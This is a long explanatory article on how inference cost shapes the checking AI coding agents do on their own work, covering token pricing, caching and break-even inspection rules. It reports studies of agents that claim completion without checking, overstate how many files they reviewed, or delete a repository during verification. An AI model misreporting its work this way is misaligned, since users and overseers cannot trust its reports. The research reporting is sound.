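# How inference cost limits the checking AI agents do on their own work

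## What a check is and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many rounds. In each round the model either writes an answer or requests a tool, such as a command or a file search, and receives the tool's result in the next round. People use agents to write and repair software, handle customer-support tickets and do research. Agents make mistakes in all of this work, but they can catch some of them. Self-verification is any checking an agent system does on its own work before delivery, from re-reading a file to having a second model review the result.

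Checking costs money because it uses inference, which means running a trained model. Providers charge for inference by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so an agent that checks more runs up a larger bill. Its user also waits longer. But an escaped error, which is a mistake that no check catches before delivery, may cost far more to repair than a check would have cost. How much checking an agent does therefore depends partly on prices. Most measurements on this question come from coding agents, whose work a computer can grade by running tests, and it is uncertain how well the figures apply to other work.

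### Agents, harnesses and effort levels

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, and determines when the work counts as finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which may be hundreds of tool calls later. This basic loop doesn't require a test, so a message announcing that the work is done ends the run even if the work is wrong.

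Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and usage is billed by the token. A model can process a long prompt in one pass, but it produces its answer one token at a time. A 200-token response, for example, takes 200 separate passes through the model (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). Output therefore costs more than input, and most of the waiting happens while the model writes.

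Users can influence how much checking many models do by changing the effort level, a setting that controls how much a model thinks and acts before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the setting affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before returning to the user, according to Hallie, who recommends raising it when the model got something wrong because it skipped a file or did not run the tests. The effort level changes the number of tokens used but not the price per token, as OpenAI notes for its own models. Martin (2026) warns in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that at the bottom of the range, Claude skips checks it would normally run on its own and gives an answer that "looks finished" but rests on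 partial information.

### Kinds of check

Checks differ in how much extra inference they need. Re-reading, in which the agent opens a file it has written and compares it with the task, needs the least. It takes a round or two and no special equipment, but it only helps if the agent checks the file against the right requirement. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organizing checks across seven coding models. It describes a run in which MiniMax-M2.5 inspected its output files and counted the rows but still missed the direction in which the task required the edges of a graph to be recorded. When instructed to verify, the model went back to that requirement and fixed the file.

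To run a compiler or a test suite, an agent needs a machine that can execute the code. The results give the agent evidence independent of its own judgment, but only about what the test covers. In another of the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a model confirmed that its program produced the correct output but overlooked the task's limit on running time.

An agent can also review its own answer by checking its reasoning for faults. This needs no test suite, so it also works for a report or a legal memo, but it uses more output tokens than reading a test result does. The weakness of self-review is that the same model made the mistake and still has the same assumptions in its prompt.

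A critic is meant to get around this. It is a separate model instance that checks the agent's work and returns findings. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the critic starts with an empty history and receives the task and the agent's changes, and in some versions also a record of everything the agent did. It can run commands in the agent's workspace but cannot edit the deliverable. In one task, the agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed all the agent's own comparisons. The critic tried a case in which a subtraction went below zero, and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where COBOL's unsigned field would have had none. The agent then reproduced the problem and fixed it.

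The last option is to produce several complete answers and choose one by running tests on each or having a model score them. Five attempts cost roughly five times as much as one, plus the cost of choosing, so this is usually the most expensive way for an agent to check its own work. It also needs a reliable way to recognize the best attempt.

An agent may run these checks unprompted, because its initial instructions mention verification, or because the harness sends a reminder after an edit. A harness can also have a completion gate, a rule that reopens the work for checking when the agent tries to finish. Some gates prompt the agent to inspect its changes, while others just reject its first attempt to finish, with an instruction to keep working.

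### How providers bill a run

Providers charge different rates for at least three kinds of tokens. Uncached input is text the model reads for the first time. Cached input is text the model has already processed in the run, and it is charged at a reduced rate each time the model reads it again. Output is everything the model generates, and Hallie points out that this includes its thinking and tool calls as well as the messages a user sees. When an agent runs a test suite, the command is output and the resulting test log is uncached input. The charge for a round is the sum, over each kind of token, of the number of tokens times the rate.

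The cached portion is usually by far the largest, because the model retains nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the harness re-sends the full context every time: the system prompt, project files, and every earlier message and tool result. An agent forty rounds into a task has to resubmit the previous thirty-nine rounds even to run a one-line command.

Caching makes this affordable. After processing a prompt, the provider keeps the model's internal working state for a while. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model continues from the saved state instead of computing it again. Bolin mentions an early bug in Codex that listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match. A cache also belongs to one model, so a critic that runs on a different model cannot use the agent's cache, and the provider charges the full input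 price for whatever the critic reads first. Some providers add a fourth rate for writing text into the cache. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the shortest-lived cache write at 1.25 times the normal input price.

### Why re-reading grows with the square of the run

Suppose every round adds *a* tokens to the history, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. Round 1 has nothing to re-read, round 2 re-reads *a* tokens, round 3 re-reads 2*a*, and round *n* re-reads (*n* − 1) × *a*. Over the whole run the total is

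*a* × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *a* × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2,

which is close to *a* × *n*² / 2 once *n* is large. (The fixed opening of the prompt adds its own length once per round on top of this.) Take 2,500 tokens per round. After 40 rounds the history holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has re-read 1.95 million along the way. After 80 rounds the history has doubled and the re-reading has reached 7.9 million, about four times as much. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, call this growth exponential. It is quadratic, which is bad enough.

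Caching discounts the squared term in the bill but does not remove it. When Bolin writes that cache hits make running the model linear rather than quadratic, he means the computation, because the machine no longer reprocesses old text. The customer still pays the cached rate for every old token in every round.

The immediate cost of a check is therefore highest late in a run. In the example above, the agent re-reads 10,000 tokens to run a check in round 5 and 97,500 to run the same check in round 40. Final checks always come late because the work isn't finished until the end.

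Early checks also add to later re-reading, because the model re-reads their results in every subsequent round. A check in round *k* that adds *m* tokens makes the model re-read about *a* × *k* tokens immediately and about *m* × (*n* − *k*) tokens in later rounds. The total rises with *k* as long as *m* is smaller than *a*, so a check with a short result, such as a test command that prints one line, still causes the most re-reading at the end of the run. A test suite that prints thousands of lines can cause more re-reading when it runs early, because its log stays in the history.

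Harnesses can interrupt the growth by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length. The amount of text the agent re-reads then grows again from a lower level, but the new text is not yet cached, and the agent may lose details that a later check needs.

### The price of one check

Zhang and colleagues calculated their costs from Alibaba Cloud's list prices as of September 2026. For Qwen3.7-Max, one of the stronger models in the comparison, a million tokens cost $1.791 as uncached input, $0.358 as cached input and $5.373 as output. A round of checking late in a run might involve 100,000 tokens of history, a test log of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output. With the history read from the cache, it costs $0.0358, the log $0.0036 and the output $0.0054, or about $0.045 in total. Re-reading the history accounts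 for four fifths of that. Without a cache, the same round would cost about $0.19.

The four-fifths share depends heavily on how much the provider discounts cached text. Alibaba charges a fifth of the input price for it. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has a cached rate of a twentieth of the input price for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fortieth for that model. The table shows the price of the same check on four models, excluding cache-write charges and assuming that a token is the same amount of text for each model, which is only roughly true.

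| Model | Re-reading 100,000 tokens | 2,000 new input tokens | 1,000 output tokens | Total | Share for re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | $0.036 | $0.004 | $0.005 | $0.045 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.100 | $0.020 | $0.050 | $0.170 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.040 | $0.016 | $0.040 | $0.096 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.020 | $0.016 | $0.040 | $0.076 | 26% |

The two Claude rows show how fast this can change. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75% between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. TechSpot reported that the company expected typical bills to fall by about 25% and those of heavily agentic applications by up to 45%. Savings of that size would mean that cache reads had made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a heavily agentic one.

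Qwen3.7-Plus, the cheaper model that served as critic for all seven coding models, costs $0.299 per million uncached input tokens and $1.194 per million output tokens. At those prices, one pass over 15,000 uncached tokens with 2,000 tokens of findings costs about $0.007, less than a sixth of the agent's own check. The critic costs less because it reads far less text and because its tokens are cheaper. Even uncached input to Qwen3.7-Plus costs less than cached input to Qwen3.7-Max.

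However, a real critic takes several rounds, in which it opens files, runs commands and re-reads the history it has built up. When Zhang and colleagues assigned four critics to each attempt at a task, the critics together cost about $0.14. That is roughly $0.035 each, five times the single-pass figure. Each critic still cost less than one late round of checking by Qwen3.7-Max in the example above. A complete attempt with one critic, including the agent's work and its revisions, averaged $0.47 across the seven models.

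### Costs outside the token bill

Running tests requires a machine as well as tokens. OpenAI charges $0.12 for 20 minutes of a hosted container with 4 GB of memory, with a five-minute minimum, so a quick test run costs at least $0.03. A container with 64 GB costs $1.92 for 20 minutes, and ten minutes of testing on it would cost ten times as much as the tokens for the GPT-6.2 Astra check in the table. For a large software project, the machine may well cost more than the tokens.

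Checks also take time, and providers charge more for faster responses. OpenAI charges three times its standard token rates for its Ultrafast service, and takes 40% off for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. The GPT-6.2 Astra check that costs $0.096 at the standard rate would cost about $0.29 at the Ultrafast rate and under $0.06 at the background rate. A slow test can also raise the token bill. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes, and its *Prompt caching* documentation specifies that the clock starts when a request begins, not when its response ends. If a test suite runs longer than that, Martin explains, the next round has to write the whole history into the cache again. At the August 2026 list prices for Fable 5.1, this raises the charge for 100,000 tokens of history from $0.025 to $1.25. Paying more for a one-hour cache avoids the problem. An agent can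 also run out of time. In one case that Zhang and colleagues report, a critic correctly found a fault, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had completed a repair.

What an agent does after a false alarm is the hardest cost to estimate. A completion gate may reject an agent's first attempt to finish automatically, without having found anything wrong, and the agent usually responds by changing something. Zhang and colleagues found that when such a rejection was phrased as a message from the user, agents edited files in 86 to 96% of runs, depending on the model. The median number of extra steps was between 12 and 19, compared with 4 to 6 when the gate only asked the agent to inspect its changes. For Qwen3.7-Max, the median after a rejection was 14. If each of those steps resembled the check priced above, the rejection would cost about $0.63, not counting the added cost of a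 longer history. Milder forms of needless checking also occur outside coding. On a customer-support benchmark, Martin found that the instruction "verify twice" made Claude Opus 5 look up the order a second time on every refund.

A check can also damage work that was fine. In one task, the agent had to set up a code repository that published web pages automatically. Qwen3.7-Max solved it under its normal instructions. With an added instruction to verify, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also removed the publishing script, and the model's attempt to rebuild them failed. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the same task after a completion gate prompted it to recheck, because it published test content and left it there.

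## How much checking agents do

Estimates of how much agents check their work depend heavily on whether researchers count rounds, tokens, commands or test files. These counts don't measure whether the checking helped, because an agent can run the same test eight times and learn nothing after the first run.

### The share of a run that goes to checking

Bai and colleagues recorded eight models working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that determine whether a repair works. Every model attempted every issue four times in the OpenHands harness, for a total of 16,000 runs. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers sorted the rounds into five phases.

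| Phase | What it includes | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Planning, preparing the environment, first reproduction of the bug | 9.98% |
| Explore | Searching the code, reading files, finding the cause | 30.37% |
| Fix | Editing and debugging | 33.53% |
| Validate | Running tests, looking for regressions | 16.59% |
| Closeout | Final checks, cleanup, summary | 9.53% |

Validation took about one round in six. Validation and closeout together took 26%, but some closeout rounds were spent deleting temporary files and writing the summary. Neither figure includes reproducing the bug, which was counted as setup, or test runs inside a debugging loop, which were counted as fixing. In one run that the researchers traced round by round, the agent wrote a script in round 10 to reproduce the bug, wrote a test script in round 17, ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, and finished in round 31.

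Validation probably accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the rounds. Re-reading cached history was the largest cost in every phase, and that cost grows as the run goes on.

The figure is much higher for ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company by giving instances of a model roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 small programming tasks, ranging from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens, while writing the first version of the code used 8.6%. ChatDev's testing stage, which looks for bugs that stop the program from running, was used in only 12 of the 30 tasks and accounted for 10.3% of the tokens in those tasks.

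The gap probably exists mainly because ChatDev requires a review, while OpenHands lets the model decide when to run a test and when to stop. ChatDev put all 30 programs through its review stage, in which the programmer and the reviewer pass the full code back and forth until they have refined it. The tasks also differ, since ChatDev starts from an empty folder and has no existing code to explore. Exploring took 30% of Sonnet 4.5's rounds.

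The definitions also differ. ChatDev's review stage includes rewriting the code in response to comments, which Bai and colleagues would have counted as fixing. Adding Sonnet 4.5's fixing rounds to its validation and closeout gives 59.65%, almost exactly ChatDev's share. The match is a coincidence, since one share is of rounds and the other of tokens, but it makes a large difference whether repairs count as checking.

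### How often a piece of work gets a check

We can't tell from a share of rounds or tokens whether an agent checked any particular change. Zhang and colleagues found that in ordinary runs, agents followed only 6.2 to 13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model, with a recognized checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. The other edits may still have been tested later, since an agent that makes ten edits and then tests them all together would score 10%.

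Whether the agent ran the finished program may be a more informative measure. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) logged this for six older models that had to write a program with a demo script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the demo in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80%, GPT-5 in 53%, GPT-5-mini in 40% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. Gemini Flash never ran it. Models that skipped the demo could still check their work in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ran the compiler an average of 3.7 times per trial. A compiler catches type errors, but it can't show that a program crashes when it runs.

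Agents can check their work far more when they are given a checker. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Claude runs without a checker lasted 92 to 177 turns and took about 17 to 27 minutes. Claude runs with one used it 35 to 114 times, lasted 212 to 968 turns and took between one and nearly four hours. Many of the extra turns presumably went to repairs. However, one GPT run had access to the checker but never used it, and finished in 22 turns.

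Outside benchmarks, the best evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. Researchers count a pull request as tested if it adds or changes test code, but they can't see whether the agent ran those tests or wrote others and deleted them. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with tests rose over time and varied between agents. Pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete, but maintainers merged them at about the same rate as the others.

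*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agent-supported pull requests with those written by people. Across all projects, the two groups changed test code about equally often, but within the same project, agent-supported pull requests did so more often. This pattern would arise if people tend to use agents in projects that already have little testing. Agents also added new tests more often than people did and updated or deleted old ones less often, so a team can't assume that agents will keep its existing tests up to date with the code.

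If an agent adds no test, there may be nothing else to catch its mistakes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents in Java and Python. In Python, the projects' existing tests covered almost none of the code the agents added. Error-handling code was poorly tested in both languages.

### Whether more checking means better work

Models that write more tests do not necessarily solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, counted how often six models created new test files on SWE-bench Verified. They used a minimal harness that recommends testing edge cases but otherwise leaves testing to the model.

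| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that solved the fewest tasks wrote test files most often. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote one and solved nearly as many tasks as the model that solved the most. GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work, because the count leaves out the project's own tests and short commands that the model ran without saving a file.

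A test in these files can assert that a result equals an expected value, so that it fails automatically when the result is wrong, or it can print the result and leave the model to notice any problem. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more prints than assertions, so much of their apparent testing was closer to exploring what the code does. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and 5 assertions per task.

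Agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.82 times). We shouldn't conclude that testing hurts, since a hard task gives an agent more reason to test. A better comparison changes the instructions and keeps the tasks the same, which Chen and colleagues did for four of the models:

- When the prompt asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it used 19.8% more output tokens and solved 359 tasks, exactly as many as before. It solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.
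- Gemini 3 Pro received a similar request. It solved five fewer tasks, and its token use hardly changed.
- When the prompt told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks out of 500.
- DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner received the same instruction. It used 32.9% fewer input tokens and solved nine fewer tasks.

None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant. But for Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped. The experiment is stronger evidence that writing tests can be expensive than that it is useless.

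Test quality may explain part of this. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent must write tests, and grades those tests partly by whether they catch deliberately broken code. Stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests, which caught more of the right failures.

Some checks are redundant. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 runs by Claude Code and by the same minimal harness with three different models, and flagged every case in which an agent repeated a test without changing the code in between. This happened in about half of Claude Code's tasks and in 83% of tasks for the worst combination of harness and model, where it accounted for 5.39% of the cost. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same module error each time. Agents repeated tests because they didn't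 know how to run the project's test suite, the output had been cut off, or they were stuck.

Redundant reading was more common and more expensive. In 64 to 92% of tasks, agents retrieved code they had already retrieved in full, which accounted for 5 to 11% of the cost. In Claude Code, half of these cases came from the main agent reading code that a subagent (a helper it had started for part of the work) had already read. The subagent had returned only a summary, so the main agent needed the text itself. Some re-reading is useful, such as when an agent edits a file with a shell command, gets no confirmation, and re-reads the file to check whether the edit worked.

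However, agents can do without much of this checking. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general rules for agents, including one to rerun tests only when the code has changed or new evidence justifies it. The rules reduced cost by 8 to 42% in six of eight settings. The share of tasks solved fell by more than the usual variation between runs in only one setting, where it fell by 1.5 percentage points.

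Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked each model's four attempts at the same problem by cost. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the next one and peaked at intermediate cost. The most expensive attempts also had many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

This is weak evidence against checking itself. The cost of an attempt includes everything the agent did, and an agent that can't find the solution tends to keep going, so failure may cause the high cost instead of resulting from it. The models used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved; the difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. The results do show that a more expensive run isn't necessarily a better-checked one.

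### Re-checking inside the model's reasoning

Models also check answers before they call any tool. A reasoning model often reaches a candidate answer while writing out its thinking, then goes over it again. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of these later passes, which it calls reflections, left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because if a model's first answer is right nine times out of ten, even a perfect check would confirm it nine times out of ten. The more worrying finding is that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they checked most where there were the fewest errors to find. These were 2025 models answering questions directly, and the pattern may be different for current agents that can run tests.

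### Agents cannot predict their own bills

An agent could in principle reserve part of its budget for a final check, but it would need to know roughly how much of the budget the rest of the work will use. Bai and colleagues tested this by having each model inspect a problem and estimate its token use before attempting a repair. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

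All eight models underestimated their token use, and the error was largest for input tokens, which are mostly re-read history. An agent that budgets using its own estimate is therefore likely to have too few tokens left at the end.

GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task itself and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much, but two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Human judgment of difficulty was not a good substitute, since nearly 7% of the problems that experts expected a developer to fix within 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

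### Claims of success without a check

An agent may report that its work is done without having checked it, though the user may assume it has. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which classifies failed agent runs, labels this an "unverified claim" if the agent could have run a substantive check but didn't. Confirming that a file exists or that its syntax is valid doesn't count as substantive. More checking could prevent this kind of failure. If the agent did run a real check of its own and got a positive result, but the work was still wrong, the paper uses the label "false success claim". Preventing that calls for a better check.

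*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the records of their actions. In all nine reports that the record contradicted, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. Six of the nine contradicted reports came from tasks in which the agent built something new, and in four of those six, the agent vouched for code that had never been run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

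Such claims are common in real use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. The reports came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. These developers are early adopters, and rates may differ for other users.

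Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside checks that really had passed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin against a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes.

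*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a broader analysis of 20,574 sessions, looked for all the ways agents departed from what developers wanted. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes it found.

The most detailed measurements concern agents whose whole task is to check something. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files for tasks such as a security audit or a check before a software release. The files always fitted into the model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model, but agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

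In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user about how much it had reviewed. It explicitly claimed a full review in just over half of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in a further 27.5%. The share of misleading responses ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to use subagents led them to cover more files, but they were no more honest when a review was still incomplete.

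The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary reviews, because the researchers made the file sets demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to have finished a task. Doing all the work takes more tokens as a task gets longer, but saying that it is done takes the same few. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, users can't rely on an agent's own report to find out when inference cost has limited its checking.

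### Who checks deployed agents

Many organizations don't rely on an agent's own assessment of its work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams with deployed agents about how they evaluate the results. Of these teams, 74% have people check the output, 52% use a model as a judge, and 42% use rule-based checks, while 39% combine a model judge with human review. The survey recorded which methods teams use, not how many outputs they check, so a team that reads one answer in a hundred counts the same as a team that reads them all.

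Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had human reviewers. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones, to catch errors the judge misses. In another deployment, an agent recommends how to deal with problems in live systems, but only an engineer can carry out the recommendation.

Session logs are a less direct measure of checking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or a commit, in 28 to 33% of Claude Code sessions whose users had at least intermediate expertise. Work in the remaining sessions may still have been checked, since a user can try the program and close the window without leaving a trace.

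## When a check is worth its price

Any check an agent could run is worth its price if the average loss it prevents is larger than its cost. Teams already make this kind of judgment when they send only low-confidence answers to a human expert, because they are deciding which answers are worth the expert's time.

### The break-even rule

Six quantities determine whether a check pays:

- *p*, the chance that the work contains an error
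- *d*, the chance that the check finds an error that is there
- *r*, the chance that the agent then repairs it
- *L*, the loss if the error escapes, over and above the cost of repairing it now
- *c*, the price of the check
- *f*, the expected cost of false alarms

The check finds an error in *p* × *d* of all tasks, and the agent repairs it in *p* × *d* × *r* of them. Each repair saves *L*, so the check is worth running when

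*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f*.

The late round of checking by Qwen3.7-Max priced earlier costs about $0.045. Suppose that one task in five contains an error, that the check finds half of these errors, and that the agent repairs nine in ten of the errors it finds. The check then prevents an escaped error in 9% of tasks. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm in 10% of tasks, and that each false alarm costs $0.63, the earlier estimate for a needless rejection. False alarms then add $0.063 per task (*f*), more than half of the total cost of $0.108, and the check pays if an escaped error costs more than $1.20. A developer on $72 an hour earns that in one minute, so with numbers like these a cheap check pays in almost any professional work.

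False alarms also matter more as agents improve. Only correct work can set off a false alarm, so as *p* falls, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct work that could be wrongly flagged. A check that was worth running on a weak model's work may not be worth running on a strong model's, unless people also trust the strong model with work where mistakes do more harm.

The rule doesn't count the time a person saves when a passing check lets them skip a review. The check saves this time even when the work was already correct.

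### Deming's rule for inspecting parts

Manufacturers have long faced the same choice when deciding whether to inspect the parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that contains a bad one. If a fraction *p* of parts are bad, inspection costs *k*₁ per part, and skipping it costs an average of *pk*₂ per part. The factory has to replace the bad parts either way, so that cost cancels out. Inspection is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂.

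This is the break-even rule for a perfect check, with *d* and *r* equal to 1 and no false alarms. If every part has the same chance of being bad, independently of the others, the calculation is the same for each part, so the rule leads to inspecting either all of them or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have saved money if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was 1.5 in 10,000, but the company tested them all, which wasted nearly $18 on every 60-circuit television. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 1 in 2,000 and the actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

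### Which of Deming's assumptions fail for agents

Deming's rule requires a process with a steady defect rate, which statisticians describe as being in statistical control. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, called this control an achievement that manufacturers reach by eliminating the special causes of variation one by one. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, analyzed several manufacturing cases and found that some processes did not become good enough to stop inspecting every item, even over a long period.

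An agent's error rate varies much more than a factory's, because one task may be to fix a typo and the next to rewrite a payment system. The break-even rule therefore no longer implies checking either everything or nothing. The rule still holds, but the agent or its harness has to apply it to each task separately, with a higher *p* for harder work and a higher *L* for more important work.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for a related problem, in which a system generates candidate answers, scores each one cheaply, and runs expensive verifications until a candidate passes. If the system knew how scores related to correctness, the best policy would be to verify a candidate only when its chance of passing exceeded a break-even threshold, and otherwise to discard it and generate another. This system verifies the candidates most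 likely to be right because it can discard the others, whereas an agent about to deliver its only answer has most to gain from checking when that answer is likely to be wrong. The best amount of verification varied widely between problems. An adaptive policy that had to learn as it went found a correct answer to every solvable problem. The cheapest fixed policy that did the same cost 2.9 times as much in competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much in competitive programming. *Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) also reports that checking selectively, according to how uncertain the system is, costs less than always checking.

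Deming also assumed that inspection finds every bad part and never rejects a good one. Language models are much less reliable inspectors, and on the medical image questions discussed below, they accepted most of the wrong answers they reviewed. Repair is also uncertain. A factory worker can replace a bad circuit with a good one from the box, but an agent has to work out a correction and may introduce a new error.

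Finally, Deming's factory tests the finished product before it leaves, so the loss from a bad part is the cost of a repair on the premises. Agents often have no final test, so the user finds the error. This makes *L* larger and harder to estimate. Deming argued that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness and the lost future business, and that the most expensive tests of a product are the ones customers carry out themselves.

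### Why each repeated check is worth less

If one check is worth its price, a second may not be. Some errors are invisible to a given checker however often it looks, because it lacks the relevant knowledge or misreads the task the same way every time. Call the share of such errors *s*, and let *d* now be the chance that one check finds an error the checker is able to see. The first check catches *p* × (1 − *s*) × *d*. Each later check has only the missed visible errors left to find, so check number *k* catches

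*p* × (1 − *s*) × *d* × (1 − *d*)^(*k* − 1).

With *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, 100 tasks contain 30 errors, 12 of them invisible and 18 visible. The table's figures are for an agent that repairs every error the checks find. The last column gives the break-even loss per escaped error for a check that costs $1, including the cost of false alarms. The check is worth running if the actual loss is higher.

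| Check | Errors caught | Errors left | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 21 | $11 |
| Second | 4.5 | 16.5 | $22 |
| Third | 2.25 | 14.25 | $44 |
| Fourth | 1.125 | 13.125 | $89 |

The break-even loss doubles with every check, and no number of checks reduces the errors below 12. Among tasks in which three checks found nothing, 17% would still contain an error. In practice, the number of errors caught may well fall faster from one check to the next, because the first check tends to catch the visible errors that are easiest to find.

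The result of the first check doesn't show any of this. A checker with no blind spot and a 30% chance of finding each remaining error on each check would also catch 9 errors on the first check. But it would catch 6.3 on the second and 4.4 on the third, and after ten checks it would have found 29 of the 30 errors, compared with 18 for the checker in the table.

Switching to a different checker can therefore catch more errors than repeating the same check. Suppose a second checker's blind spot also covers 40% of errors but is unrelated to the first checker's. If it replaced the first checker on the second check, it would catch 6.3 errors instead of 4.5, and if it did so only on the fourth, it would catch 4.3 instead of 1.1. If both checkers had the same blind spot, switching would catch no additional errors.

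### Why models miss their own mistakes

A model that checks itself tends to have a large *s*, because whatever led it to the mistake is still there when it looks again. Early results were more encouraging, with studies reporting that models gained about 7 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and about 15 on a test of common sense by reviewing their answers.

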